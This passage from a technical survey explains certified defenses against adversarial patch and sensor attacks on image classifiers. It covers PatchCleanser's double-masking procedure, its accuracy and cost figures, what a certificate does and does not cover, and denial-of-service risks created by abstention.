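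Comparing inputs works only if they carry some of the same information. In the road scenes, where all three inputs show the same objects, the detector identified the altered input at least 93% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where motion and sound reveal less about each other, it did so 73% to 89% of the time. It also recognized only 67% of the unaltered kitchen inputs as unaltered. These test results don't guarantee the same performance against a stronger attack, which might do more damage.

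The defense also assumes that there are at least three modalities and that the attacker alters only one. With two, a disagreement can't show which is wrong. With three, an attacker who alters two of them consistently makes the intact one look wrong, and the system discards its only good evidence. To be sure of outvoting m altered sources, a system needs at least 2m + 1 sources. With fewer, it needs outside information, such as knowing that an attacker can't reach one of the sensors. The sources also have to be separate enough that one change can't alter several of them. A sticker in the scene, for example, could alter both a camera image and a depth map computed from stereo images.

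### Limiting influence without estimating reliability

A system can instead limit how far any one source can move the answer, without judging which source is bad. If three sensors read 20, 21 and 40 m, the average is 27 m but the median is 21 m. The median stays at 21 m even if the false reading grows to 4,000 m, however reliable that sensor appears.

Researchers have applied this idea to patch attacks, in which an attacker controls every pixel in a small region of a picture but none outside it, for example by adding a printed sticker. Some defenses use features that each depend on only a small part of the picture. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how many of these features a patch can affect. If the patch is p pixels wide, each feature depends on a region r pixels wide, and neighboring features are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s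 features in any one row, rounded up. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 8 features. The system can then take a vote among all the features. However, defenses that use such narrow features recognize objects less well. PatchGuard, one such defense, correctly classified only 54.6% of unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, while standard networks exceed 80%.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defense that works with any image classifier. The defense covers parts of the image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

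1. The designer assumes a maximum patch size and lays out a set of masks so that a patch of that size, wherever it is, lies completely inside at least one of them.
2. The system applies one mask at a time and classifies each version of the picture. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, the system takes each answer that differs from the majority, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the answer stays the same throughout, the system returns it.
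4. If no minority answer passes this test, the system returns the majority answer.

A typical picture is 224 pixels wide, and a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of it. Six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks. The positions are 33 pixels apart, so each mask must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide for at least one to cover the whole patch, wherever it is.

Suppose the classifier is right about the unaltered picture whichever two masks cover it. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the 36 masks hides it completely and the classifier gives the right answer for that version, so the answers can't all agree on a wrong class. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes step 3, because adding a second mask to a picture with no visible patch doesn't change the answer. A wrong minority answer fails step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer.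 The system therefore returns the right answer whatever the patch contains. No step depends on how trustworthy a region looks, so an attacker gains nothing by making the patch look reliable.

To certify a picture, the designer tests the classifier on the unaltered picture under each of the 666 combinations of one or two masks. If the classifier is right every time, no single patch of the assumed size can change the answer.

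The same reasoning applies to sensors, with one mask to hide each sensor. With three sensors, two masks leave one, so the guarantee requires every sensor to give the right answer by itself. With two sensors, two masks leave none, so the method can't guarantee anything.

### Accuracy and cost

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's best version correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered photographs, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without a defense. It certified 62.1% of photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, while the best earlier defense in the comparison certified 26.0%. The drawback is computing time, since the most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per picture. A setting with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3%.

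Xiang, Wu and colleagues reduced the computation by running the network's early layers once and masking the features they produce, so only the later layers run repeatedly. Their fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network. The certified accuracy of these versions is over 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defenses, though lower than PatchCleanser's.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim a larger improvement with *CertMask*, which uses a single round of masks arranged so that k of them hide any patch. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on the test where PatchCleanser reached 62.1%. If the answers for the masked images disagree, their system returns a class that appears exactly k times. But the theorems in the main text cover only how many masks hide a patch, so they don't rule out a patch that makes a wrong class also appear exactly k times among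 the masks that miss it. PatchCleanser uses its second round of masks to catch this kind of attack, so the CertMask claim needs an independent check.

A mask that hides a patch can also hide the evidence a classifier needs, as an overly strict speech mask does. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 pictures of German traffic signs. It certified only 1.7% of them with one normally trained classifier and 4.8% with another. A mask over the center of a speed limit sign hides the digits, and with the smaller classifier, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs. On pictures with actual attack patches, the larger classifier was right 74.6% of the time with the defense and 76.6% without it.

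Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the smaller classifier and 60.0% for the larger one, and raised the larger one's accuracy under attack to 85.7%. They designed the attacks to fool the undefended classifier. An attack designed for the defense might lower the 85.7%, but it couldn't lower it below the certified 60.0% as long as the patch stayed within the assumed size.

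### What a certificate covers

A certified accuracy of 62.1% means that no attacker who stays within the assumed limits can reduce accuracy on those test pictures below 62.1%. The limits concern the size, shape and number of the patches, and relaxing them lowers the certified accuracy. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but only 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. It certified 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. In the main tests, it certified 20.5% against a patch covering a quarter of the picture. The guarantee does not cover patches larger than the designer assumed.

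The certificate also doesn't cover changes spread across the whole picture, such as fog or the small changes used in the attacks on fused systems, because no mask can remove them.

Certified accuracy also doesn't guarantee the answer for any particular picture in use. The designer needs the correct label to compute the certificate, so certified accuracy on test pictures only estimates how robust the system will be on new ones. A new picture may also already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the usual test, with the classifier's own answer in place of the label, can't certify a picture whose patch has changed that answer, even if the defense recovers the right class.

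Their own method applies up to four masks at once and can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, it classified 81.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and certified 39.5%. Only 15.6% were sure to remain certifiable after an attacker added a patch. With 16-pixel patches, it certified 57.8%, and 38.7% were sure to remain certifiable. The method still assumes a maximum patch size and at most one patch per picture.

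### Alerts and denial of service

A defense has an easier task if it can raise an alert instead of answering. Minority Reports, an earlier defense, uses masks to detect a patch without trying to recover the right answer. An attacker can keep the masked versions from disagreeing only by making them all give the same wrong answer. That is impossible if the classifier is right with each mask alone, and more pictures meet this condition than meet the one for pairs of masks.

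Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal found that Minority Reports could certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet photographs, but an alert is worth less than a correct answer. When they set both defenses to an accuracy of about 84% on unaltered photographs, each certified about 60%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that with some detectors, if the classifier is already wrong about the unaltered picture, an attacker can preserve the wrong answer without triggering a warning.

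*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) distinguishes integrity violations, in which a system accepts a malicious input as legitimate, from availability violations, in which legitimate users can't get service. Abstention helps prevent wrong answers but makes it easier to deny service. Suppose a system handles 1,000 inputs a day and refers the most doubtful 5% to staff who can check 50. If an attacker makes another 20% look doubtful, the staff receive 250 cases and leave 200 unchecked, which disrupts the service without causing any wrong answers.

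*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) considers attackers who interfere with a system's training and then trigger abstention. The fallback either performs worse than the main system or becomes unavailable. The danger is greatest where no person can take over, as in a driverless car. A sticker that makes such a car stop in a highway lane could do as much harm as one that makes it misread a sign. PatchCleanser always answers, so an attacker can't force it to abstain, but its answer may be wrong on a picture it couldn't have certified.

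A designer who sets a threshold with Chow's rule on natural inputs will underestimate the loss from abstaining under attack, because the attacker influences how often the model abstains. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) counts both wrong answers and abstentions caused by an attacker as losses, and the loss for an abstention depends on how much the attacker changed the input. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a tradeoff between performance on ordinary inputs and robustness to attack, whatever rule the designer uses to choose which inputs to reject.
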